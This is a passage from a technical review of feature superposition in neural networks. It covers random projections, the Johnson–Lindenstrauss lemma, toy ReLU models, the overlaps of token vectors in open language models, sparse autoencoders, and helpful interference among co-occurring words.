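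If z lists how often a word occurs in each text, the word's vector is Az, where the columns of A are the index vectors. If the index vectors were one-hot, Az would be the word's row in the full table. Sahlgren, in *An Introduction to Random Indexing*, therefore describes the method as a random projection of the table and justifies it with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A is very close to the sparse kind of matrix that Kane and Nelson analysed ten years later. About 96% of pairs of index vectors have no nonzero position in common, and most of the others have an overlap of 1/8 or −1/8.

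On a collection of 37,600 texts, Kanerva and colleagues got 35–44% of the synonym questions right, and 48–51% after rounding every entry to −1, 0 or 1. Using neighbouring words instead of whole texts as contexts raised the score to 62–70%. So nearly orthogonal index vectors worked about as well as orthogonal ones, though the comparison is only approximate because Landauer and Dumais used different texts.

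The synonym test only compares one word's vector with four others, without recovering which texts the word came from. The lemma applies well to this use because it guarantees that random projection approximately preserves the inner products between vectors on a fixed list. Storing features in a network is harder because later layers have to recover individual features from the sum.

### Hyperdimensional computing

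Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, turned random vectors into a general method of computation that includes reading items back. Each new item gets a random string of 10,000 bits. Two such strings differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, and fewer than one string in a million differs from a given string in fewer than 4,760 places. If the bits are written as +1 and −1 and the vectors are scaled to unit length, 4,760 differences correspond to an overlap of 0.048. Kanerva points out that the space has only 10,000 mutually orthogonal vectors but a huge number of nearly orthogonal ones, so new vectors can be drawn without checking them against the old ones.

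A sum of vectors represents a set of items. To read the set, the system compares the sum with an "item memory", which holds a clean copy of every vector in use. It takes the best match, subtracts it from the sum and repeats. Kanerva notes that this works only for small sets.

Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, analysed a simpler readout, which counts an item as present if its vector's inner product with the sum is at least ½. They proved that this readout is correct for every set of up to k items if all overlaps are below 1/(2k). For sets of up to five items, overlaps below 0.1 are enough.

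The method is still in use. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (Kanerva, 2025) applies it to human and animal learning. The method's two main assumptions hold because the designer draws the directions at random and keeps a list of them. In a trained network, training sets the directions, and researchers have to discover what the features are.

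### A network with known features

The idea that networks store extra features along overlapping directions came from several places. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to early studies by Arora and colleagues and by Goh of embeddings, the vectors models use to represent words and other items. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed it as an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. But nobody had clearly shown a network doing this, which is hard when the true features are unknown.

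In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues solved this problem by generating artificial data. Each input is a vector z of n feature values. Each feature is independently active with a fixed probability p, and its value is a random number between 0 and 1 when active and zero otherwise. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its error in the loss.

The network maps z to d numbers, Az, and then reconstructs z with the same matrix. There are two versions:

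linear: z′ = AᵀAz + b

ReLU: z′ = ReLU(AᵀAz + b)

Here b is a list of constants called biases, one for each feature. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)². The entries of AᵀA are the inner products between feature directions, so each feature's probe is its own direction, as in the triangle example at the start.

The linear version never gains from superposition. It stores the d most important features along orthogonal directions and drops the rest, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues explain this by adapting a result of Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, in which the loss is roughly

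Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. For example, with three equally important features in two dimensions, dropping one feature gives a loss of 1. The triangle keeps all three, but its six ordered pairs each have an overlap of −½, so interference gives a loss of 6 × ¼ = 1.5. Shortening the three arrows reduces the total loss to 1 at best.

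### What the ReLU changes

If features are rare enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. When feature i alone is active at full strength, the ReLU version's error in another feature j adds Iⱼ · ReLU(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)² to the loss. This term is zero if the overlap ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is negative and the bias bⱼ is zero. It is also zero if the overlap is small and positive and the bias is negative enough to cancel it. A negative bias also lowers feature j's own reading, but a longer aⱼ partly compensates.

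The smallest case has two features, each with importance 1, and one dimension. If the network drops one feature, its best output for that feature is the average value, p/2, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. The network can also store the features in opposite directions, as 1 and −1. With zero bias, this causes an error only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3. This is smaller than the error from dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.01 it is about a hundredth as large.

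Elhage and colleagues made this comparison for a range of importances and also trained networks on each case. In both the comparison and the trained networks, the best arrangement changes abruptly as p or the importance crosses a boundary. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiment and found another arrangement, in which both features have the same direction. It appears when both features are important and often active.

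### Opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons

How the network stores five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions depends on how often they are active. If they are always active, it stores the two most important ones at a right angle. At p = 0.2, it stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stores all five as a pentagon, which has some positive overlaps and needs negative biases.

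Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with the formula

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ⟨âᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others gets 1. Each member of an opposite pair gets ½, and each member of a triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.

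The measured values clustered at a few such fractions. Besides pairs and triangles, the features also formed tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions, 3/4), pentagons (five features in two dimensions, 2/5) and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions, 3/8). Different groups occupied orthogonal subspaces, so features interfered only within their own group. Opposite pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of p.

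*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) later gave this pattern some support by citing a proof that the measure is optimal when the groups are orthogonal to one another and each group is a tight frame, meaning that its vectors cover every direction in their subspace equally.

These arrangements are very different from random directions. If 60 features form 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, each direction has an overlap of −1 with one other direction and 0 with the remaining 58. Random directions would each typically have an overlap of about 0.18, positive or negative, with all 59 others. The lemma limits the size of the largest overlap, and by that standard opposite pairs are the worst possible arrangement. They work in the toy model because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active.

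The directions also depend on which features occur together. The network tended to make features orthogonal if they were always active at the same time. If there wasn't enough room, it placed them side by side or merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In one network with two sets of ten co-occurring features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. A random projection can't do this, because its directions don't depend on the data.

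Superposition also made the networks easier to attack. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their small overlaps with one direction add up to a large error. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It also closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the main results. It is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought in some ways "too elegant to be true".

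### From the lemma to a number of features

Elhage and colleagues mention the lemma before describing these experiments, in a short list of mathematical results that make superposition plausible, but they don't use it in the experiments themselves. They note that at most d vectors can be orthogonal in d dimensions, but that exp(d) vectors can be "almost orthogonal", with cosines below ε, and refer the reader to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. They don't specify how the exponent depends on ε, which matters a great deal at the width of an actual model.

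We represent each of n features by a one-hot vector, so the features are exactly orthogonal in n dimensions. We then multiply these vectors by a random matrix with d rows, whose entries are random signs divided by √d. Each feature's direction in d dimensions is now one column of the matrix.

By the calculation for random signs in the previous section, which Thomas and colleagues also use for hyperdimensional computing, all the overlaps can be within ε if d is at least 4 ln n / ε². Solving for n gives

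n ≤ exp(dε²/4).

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) instead applies the lemma to the one-hot vectors and the origin, which also gives exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors, but with a weaker constant.

The table gives the result for d = 4,096, which is the width of Mistral 7B and the smallest LLaMA models in Luisto's list.

| Overlaps below ε | Angles within | dε²/4 | Directions guaranteed |
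|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° of a right angle | 2.56 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° of a right angle | 10.24 | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 11.5° of a right angle | 40.96 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The first figure is useless, because 4,096 dimensions already contain 4,096 directions with no overlap. The formula guarantees more than that only when ε is above about 0.09. Random directions really are a poor choice at ε = 0.05, because 4,096 of them form 8.4 million pairs, and we expect about 11,500 of those pairs to have an overlap larger than 0.05.

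As at a width of 768, the space can hold far more directions at the same tolerance than the proof guarantees. The polynomial construction from the section on sparse projections, with arithmetic modulo 61 and polynomials of degree 3 or less, gives 13.8 million directions in 3,721 dimensions, with no overlap above 3/61, or about 0.049.

The count changes so quickly because ε is squared and then multiplied by 1,024 in the exponent. Doubling ε quadruples the exponent, which raises the number of directions to the fourth power. Each count in the table is therefore the fourth power of the one above, apart from rounding. The overlap of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. An overlap of 0.05 is about 3 standard deviations from zero and happens fairly often, while an overlap of 0.2 is almost 13 from zero and practically never happens.

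Depending on ε, the formula therefore guarantees fewer features than dimensions or far more than any model could use. The ε a network can tolerate depends on how many features are active at once, how the network reads them and how serious errors are, none of which the lemma determines.

### Room for features and use of that room

Other authors have drawn stronger conclusions from the lemma. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses it to allow a number of nearly orthogonal features exponential in d, without specifying the constant in the exponent. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, describes the superposition hypothesis as grounded in the lemma and holds that networks use the capacity it allows, but also finds that the standard formula greatly underestimates how tightly trained models pack their directions. *Why Neural Networks Work* (2022) comes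 closer to treating the network itself as random, using almost-orthogonal random vectors as the rows of a matrix that extracts features from an input.

The lemma shows that a d-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* describes it as a theorem about "a prescribed finite set, not random semantic features". It doesn't imply that training will find such directions, or that a network will benefit from using them. In the toy model, the linear and ReLU versions have the same number of dimensions, and therefore the same room, but only the ReLU version stores extra features, and only when the features are sparse enough.

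The lemma also does not imply that learned directions are random. The toy model's opposite pairs and its treatment of co-occurring features are direct evidence that training can produce very different arrangements. Later researchers have measured overlaps between feature directions in language models to find out how far those arrangements also differ from random ones.

The definition of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires that a decoder of a specified kind can recover each feature to a given accuracy. Small pairwise overlaps alone don't guarantee such recovery, because interference adds up when many features are active.

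Elhage and colleagues themselves reached a much smaller count once they took this into account. They used results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. In many settings, reliable recovery requires d to be at least proportional to k ln(n/k). If every feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Substituting pn for k gives

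n ≤ C · d / (p ln(1/p))

for some constant C. The number of recoverable features is therefore at most proportional to d for a given p, so doubling the width doubles the limit, whereas it squares the number of nearly orthogonal directions. For d = 4,096 and p = 0.001, the limit is about 593,000 features times C, with about 593 times C active at once. The connection to the toy model isn't exact, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, but the bound applies even to decoders much more powerful than a single ReLU layer.

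## Sizes of overlaps in language models, 2025–2026

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so we can't measure all their overlaps as we can in a toy model. Two recent studies instead measured overlaps between token vectors, which we can read directly from a model's weights. A language model has an input vector and an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The residual stream starts as the input vector, and the inner product of the output vector with the final activations gives that token's score as the next token. There are usually many more tokens than dimensions, so some of these vectors must overlap.

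### Typical and extreme overlaps of random directions

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of pairwise overlaps among n random directions in d dimensions when both numbers are large. The overlaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, regardless of n. The largest overlap does depend on n, and its square multiplied by d is about 4 ln n − ln ln n, plus a random amount that doesn't grow with n.

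The largest overlap between one direction and any of the others falls between these two. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) derive the exact distribution of this largest overlap and use its average over all directions to describe how crowded a set is. The average is about 0.15 for their artificial data, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

Meta's Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. For 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the overlaps is 0.016. A given direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.067, and the largest overlap among all 512 million pairs is about 0.094. Any comparison between a model and chance has to use the same statistic for both.

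### Loss and width in a toy model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to explain why wider language models have a lower loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. They started from the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, but varied the features' frequency instead of their importance. Their largest experiments used 10,240 features, with one active on average, and widths from 8 to 1,024.

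Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. With positive weight decay, the model kept roughly the d most frequent features and gave the others vectors of almost zero length. They called this weak superposition. They also tried negative values, which made their update rule push each feature's vector towards length 1. Nearly all the features then kept a vector, so the vectors had to overlap. They called this strong superposition.

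In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model leaves out, so it depends on how common they are. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1).

In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When one feature is active at full strength, the reading for another is off by about the overlap between them, so the squared error is about the squared overlap, which averages about 1/d. The loss should then be proportional to 1/d for many frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues tested this by fitting the loss to 1/dᵃ. They found a = 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. The exponent was clearly larger only for steep power laws (α above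 about 1.5), where it was close to 2(α − 1).

Unless every vector is pushed towards length 1, training can leave some features almost unrepresented. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at once. Narrow models represented some features well and others hardly at all, although nothing distinguished the features beforehand. Models had to exceed a critical width before every feature got a vector and the loss fell roughly as 1/d. The critical width grows in proportion to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active at once. In this case, it is about 265 times a constant of order 1.

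Guo and colleagues also predicted the loss with a theory that ignores the arrangement of the directions. It treats interference as Gaussian noise whose size depends on the smallest mean squared overlap that Welch's bound allows. The predictions were close to the trained models' losses, so we probably can't learn much from a loss curve about how a model arranges its directions.

### Four families of language models

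Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. None of the output vectors had a length near zero, which meets their criterion for strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/d.

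The mean squared overlap of the output vectors fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They report an exponent only for the loss. They evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted C/dᵃ plus a constant to the loss, with the same C and a throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

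These exponents are close to the predicted 1, but wider models usually also have more layers, which could lower the loss for other reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory in which the loss falls as 1/d without superposition, because parts of the network do the same task with independent errors that average out. They consider this theory relevant mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. Still, an exponent near 1 fits more than one explanation, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the measurements do not identify the mechanism behind the loss.

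### What the mean squared overlap misses

Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. By Welch's bound, even the best-spread directions average almost as much when their number, n, is much larger than d. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the two averages differ by about 1.5%. An average of 1/d would therefore rule out heavy overall overlap, but it wouldn't distinguish random directions from the best-spread ones.

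The mean squared overlap can't even show whether features are duplicates. If each axis of a 4,096-dimensional space is assigned eight features, there are 32,768 features in total. Each is orthogonal to all the others except the seven that share its direction, and no readout can tell those eight apart. Yet the mean squared overlap is 7/32,767, or 0.000214, which is exactly the minimum for that many vectors and slightly less than the random value of 0.000244. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues discuss this case.

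The variance of the absolute overlaps is more informative. It is zero if all the overlaps have the same size, about 0.36/d for random directions, and about 0.87/d for the duplicates. Liu and colleagues calculated it for the well-represented features in their toy models. It was mostly much smaller than for random vectors, especially when the features were about equally common, so training had spread those directions more evenly than chance would. They also calculated the variance for the language models, but combined it with the mean into a single mean square for the comparison with 1/d.

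### Two classes of models

Guha measured the overlaps between input vectors in 45 open models to estimate ε, the largest overlap between unrelated directions in a model. In many of the models, most overlaps are close to zero, but a longer tail of positive overlaps comes from related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha sets ε at the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, and treats this as the boundary between the tail and the rest.

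The models fall into two classes, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. In the second class, even the average overlap is well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of these 14 models use a single matrix for both the input and output vectors. Guha concludes that the models in this class don't use superposition for their token vectors.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a high average overlap may only mean that all the vectors share a component, which can be harmless. In a standard output layer, the probability of each next token depends only on the differences between the scores. If a model has a separate output matrix, adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. The overlaps can still change a lot. For example, if the output vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, adding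 another vector of length 1 that is nearly orthogonal to all of them raises every overlap to about ½. Subtracting the average vector before measuring overlaps would be more informative, but neither Guha nor Liu and colleagues do this.

The small Qwen2.5 models appear in both studies and use one matrix for both purposes, so the measurements should agree. Guha doesn't give the mean square, but we can get a lower limit from ε. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the mean square is μ² + σ², which is at least (μ + 2σ)²/5, or ε²/5. For the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this limit is 23/d, 21/d and 18/d. Their squared overlaps may well shrink in proportion to 1/d, as Liu and colleagues report, but they are far larger than those of random directions.

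### Does training pack vectors better than chance?

Guha estimates ε at 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. With C = 8, a constant from the literature, the lemma's formula for the number of nearly orthogonal directions, n ≤ exp(dε²/C), gives 8 directions. Guha then generated random vectors, kept the best of 1,000 draws for each n and d, and fitted C to the results, which gave C ≈ 3.03 and 277 directions. Since the model has 32,000 token vectors, Guha concludes that training packs them far more tightly than chance would.

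This compares two different quantities, because the lemma's ε is an upper limit on the overlap of every pair, while Guha's ε is the upper end of the typical range. If the overlaps followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of the 512 million pairs, or 12 million, would exceed Guha's ε.

Guha does not test the argument on random vectors. For 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's method gives ε = 0.031. Then dε² is 4, and with C = 3.03 the formula allows only about 4 directions. The argument therefore implies that these random vectors pack thousands of times better than random vectors can, which is a contradiction. The formula gives about 4 directions for any width and any number of random vectors, because two standard deviations are always 2/√d.

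A fair comparison, between 0.0645 and 0.031, gives the opposite result. Typical pairs of tokens in Llama 2 7B overlap about twice as much as random directions. Guha doesn't list the mean and standard deviation separately, but whatever each contributes to ε, the mean squared overlap is at least 3.4 times the random value. In all 31 models in the low class, ε exceeds 2/√d, by factors from 1.4 for Phi 2 to 4.5 for Llama 2 70B. Related tokens probably account for some of the excess and a shared component for some of the rest, but Guha's figures don't show how much.

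Guha also observes that ε tends to be smaller in wider models and suggests that greater width favours tighter orthogonality, but notes that few of the models are very wide. However, the overlaps of random directions also shrink with width, and relative to them ε seems to grow. It is 1.4 to 1.7 times the random value in the three low-class models with a width of 2,048, and 2.0 to 4.5 times in the four with a width of 8,192 or more.

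### What optimized vectors can do

Guha has better evidence that an arrangement can beat chance, though it comes from vectors outside any language model. Starting from random vectors, Guha raised every overlap to a power between 40 and 60, added up the results and adjusted the vectors to reduce the total. With such high powers, the largest overlaps dominate the sum, so this mostly pushes the worst pairs apart. The experiments covered widths from 32 to 4,096 and up to 32,000 vectors. The largest remaining overlap closely followed

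ε = √(C ln(n/d) / d),

with C ≈ 1.29.

For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.025, compared with 0.094 for random vectors. This also casts doubt on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that the best arrangement is essentially no better than a random one at practical network sizes. Their procedure for making directions more orthogonal minimizes the sum of the squared overlaps, which can fall only slightly when n is much larger than d. That may be why they saw little benefit at large widths.

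The table compares four sets of about 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Most of the figures follow from the formulas above and do not appear in the papers.

| Vectors | Root mean square overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0156 | about 0.094 |
| Optimized by Guha's method | between 0.0146 and 0.025 | about 0.025 |
| Eight copies of each axis | 0.0146 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B input vectors | at least 0.029 | not reported |

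The root mean square overlap in Llama 2 7B is larger than the largest overlap in the optimized set. Training doesn't arrange token vectors like the optimized set, and it has no obvious reason to. It's useful for a model to place "cat" near "cats", whereas Guha's procedure treats every overlap as equally bad.

### Forty million directions

Guha estimated how many directions Llama 2 7B has room for, using a version of the formula with four fitted constants instead of one. For ε = 0.0645, this version gives about 40 million, while the version with one constant gives 2.2 billion. Both fit the experiments well, but the disagreement isn't surprising, because the largest set in the experiments had 32,000 vectors, less than a thousandth of either estimate.

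The choice of two standard deviations matters even more. If the mean overlap is close to zero, using three would raise the estimate from 40 million to about 60 billion. Guha acknowledges that the absolute numbers are unreliable for this reason and recommends using them only to compare models. However, the method gives higher estimates for models whose token vectors overlap more, and it's hard to see why less orthogonal vectors should mean more room. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their values of ε are 0.100 and 0.044, so Guha's table gives the first model room for 8 × 10¹⁵ directions and the second room for 44 million.

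The form of the formula has better support than the numbers it produces. Guha found by trial that ln(n/d) fits much better than ln n. Two months later, Jain proved the sharp bound that the error for n points in d dimensions is at most a constant times √(ln(2 + n/d)/d), which has the same logarithm apart from the 2. Both improve on a random projection by adjusting the vectors or the map to the particular list, which a random projection can't do. Jain's theorem covers every list of points, while Guha's experiments cover only the images of one-hot vectors. The fitted formula multiplies the square root by about 1.1, whereas the factor in Jain's proof is at least 40, so the experiments suggest that the theorem's constant is much larger than necessary for stored features.

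For one-hot vectors, however, even ln(n/d) doesn't give the true limit. The polynomial construction exceeds the capacity that Guha calls an upper bound. It fits 13.8 million directions into 3,721 dimensions, while Guha's formula with four constants allows only about 1.2 million for the same largest overlap. The formula describes what one optimization method achieved.

### Directions inside the model

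Token vectors may be poor stand-ins for features in the middle layers. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, and that the overlaps are distributed differently at the input and the output. So the two sets of vectors have different geometry even though they represent the same tokens in the same number of dimensions. Guha describes the extension from tokens to features as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on the activations of intermediate layers.

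Researchers usually look for feature directions in language models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports overlaps from two autoencoders for Gemini, Google's language model. In each autoencoder, the paper selects the directions that best match 23 one- and two-letter prefixes starting with "a". Two of the prefixes share a direction, which leaves 22 directions and 231 pairs. The median overlap is 0.144 in the autoencoder with 32,768 directions and 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

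For random directions, the median would be close to zero at any width, so the first autoencoder's directions clearly tend to have positive overlaps. The second median is consistent with chance, but the individual overlaps could still be large, because positive and negative ones can balance. The two autoencoders also differ in how many directions they use at once, 64 in one and 128 in the other. The overlaps depend so much on the choice of autoencoder that neither median is strong evidence of how Gemini itself arranges these features. The sample is also small and consists of closely related features.

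Autoencoders make mistakes even on data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested several kinds on their artificial data, where every feature has a fixed direction by design. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 for detecting when a feature is active, while linear probes trained with the correct answers scored 0.97.

Overlaps of the size expected between random directions would not show that a model's own directions are random either. An autoencoder's directions can look random simply because they started out random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

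## Which features overlap in trained networks, 2023–2026

A random projection assigns overlaps without regard to meaning. The directions for "cat" and "kitten" are as likely to be orthogonal as those for "cat" and "parliament", and drawing a new random matrix gives every pair a new overlap unrelated to the first. A trained network's overlaps could have exactly the spread expected by chance and still follow a pattern, because the spread doesn't depend on which pairs overlap. Besides measuring the sizes of the overlaps, we can therefore check whether related features overlap more than unrelated ones, and whether separately trained networks give the same pairs similar overlaps.

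### Directions from sparse autoencoders

To compare features by meaning, researchers first need their directions, which they usually estimate with sparse autoencoders. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe a simple version. From a vector of activations x with d entries, the autoencoder computes a longer list of values z = ReLU(Wx + b). It then rebuilds the activations as x′ = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ, where each vᵢ is a learned direction. Training minimizes

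‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large values, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows how the penalty helps. When feature 2 alone is active, the activations are (−½, 0.87). An autoencoder with directions along the positive and negative axes would represent them with the values ½ and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. With the triangle's directions, it would use a single value of 1, so the penalty would be lower.

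But the penalty can also be lower for the wrong directions. If features 1 and 2 always occur together, their activations add up to (½, 0.87), which has length 1. The penalty is then 1 if the autoencoder uses one direction for the combination, and 2 if it uses the two true directions. An autoencoder may therefore merge features that often occur together, and a very large one may split a single feature among several nearby directions.

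Anthropic (2023) trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and a later study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that related features cluster instead of spreading apart.

Close neighbours alone aren't evidence that a network places related features together, because random directions have them too. Among 131,072 random directions in 512 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.19 with its nearest neighbour. Chance can't explain neighbours that are related in meaning, but some of this clustering could come from the way the autoencoder merges and splits features. It therefore helps to study a network whose features are known.

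### Ten thousand words with known directions

Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every listed word that appears in them and a 0 for the rest, so it ignores word order and repetition. The training data contained about 1.6 million such inputs.

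The network is the ReLU version of the 2022 toy model. Its features are the n = 10,000 words, all equally important. The words occur together in the complicated patterns of real text, unlike the toy model's artificial features.

When the network reconstructs word i, the reading is

z′ᵢ = ReLU(‖aᵢ‖²zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩zⱼ + bᵢ).

The sum is the interference. In the usual account, it is noise that the network keeps small or removes with the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues show that it can also supply part of the correct answer.

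The smallest case is a pair of words that always appear together, stored in one dimension. If both have the direction 0.71, each word contributes ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's. With no bias, both readings are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent. The overlap is 1, the worst possible value by the lemma's standard, but the network makes no errors because neither word ever appears alone. It would fail on a one-hot vector, which represents one word without the other, because both readings would be ½.

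The same thing can happen with many features. Without the ReLU, the best network finds the d directions along which the data vary most, called the principal components, and AᵀA projects every input onto them. If the data vary in no more than d directions, then after averages are subtracted, this projection leaves every input unchanged. The interference must then equal (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ, the part of zᵢ that the word's own direction does not supply.

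A random projection can't use this, because it treats all combinations of features alike, whether or not they occur. The lemma's guarantee covers both one-hot vectors and vectors for real texts. A trained network only has to reconstruct the texts, so it can be less accurate on combinations that never appear.

### December and Christmas

Real text only approximately fits into a few directions, so the network combines helpful interference with the ReLU. In one of Prieto and colleagues' examples, the network is given the word "Christmas" alone and reconstructs it as 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" raise the reconstructed value when they are also present.

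The reading of 0.2 is from the trained network, but the other numbers below are illustrative. Suppose "Christmas" contributes 0.5 to its own reading and has a bias of −0.3. The twelve months point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and "Christmas" points the same way as "December". If their inner product is 0.15, a month m steps from December has an inner product of 0.15 × cos(30° × m) with "Christmas", which is 0.13 for November and January and −0.15 for June.

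| Words present | Own contribution | Interference | Reading for "Christmas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Christmas, December | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Christmas, November, December, January | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Christmas, June | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| December | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| November, December, January | 0 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| All twelve months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither December alone nor a list of all twelve months produces a false reading for "Christmas". The bias outweighs December's contribution, and the contributions of all twelve months cancel because the months are arranged in a circle. The drawback is that the reading is weak when a text about June mentions Christmas, and a text about winter that never mentions it produces a faint false reading.

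In the trained network, interference improved the readings for "Christmas" and "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out texts that contained each word. Random overlaps would lower a word's reading about as often as they raised it, so this is good evidence that the overlaps follow the data. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames in isolation, but it accounted for more than half of their variance in context.

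### Width, weight decay and the circle of months

Prieto and colleagues found the circle from the example in a network with d = 1,000. When they plotted the twelve month directions in the plane where those directions vary the most, the months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

This pattern comes from the text, where January occurs with February and December more often than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are, the strongest patterns of variation, other than one common to all months, are usually a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year. Plotting each month by these two values gives a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the raw word data, without using a network.

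Whether a network uses such patterns depends on its width. In a smaller experiment, a ReLU network stored 12 artificial features correlated around a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, like those in the 2022 toy model. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

The networks trained on text changed in a similar way. With d = 200, the word directions formed clear clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and personal names. The clusters were weaker with d = 800, but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Different groups of words changed at different widths. As d grew, the directions for months became nearly orthogonal while those for Roman numerals still lay in an ordered pattern.

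Weight decay encourages words to share directions because sharing requires smaller weights. If the network reads each of n words mainly from its own direction, each direction must have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. For a projection onto d principal components, they add up to exactly d. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, sharing reduces the total from about 10,000 to 1,000. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which may encourage sharing in those models too.

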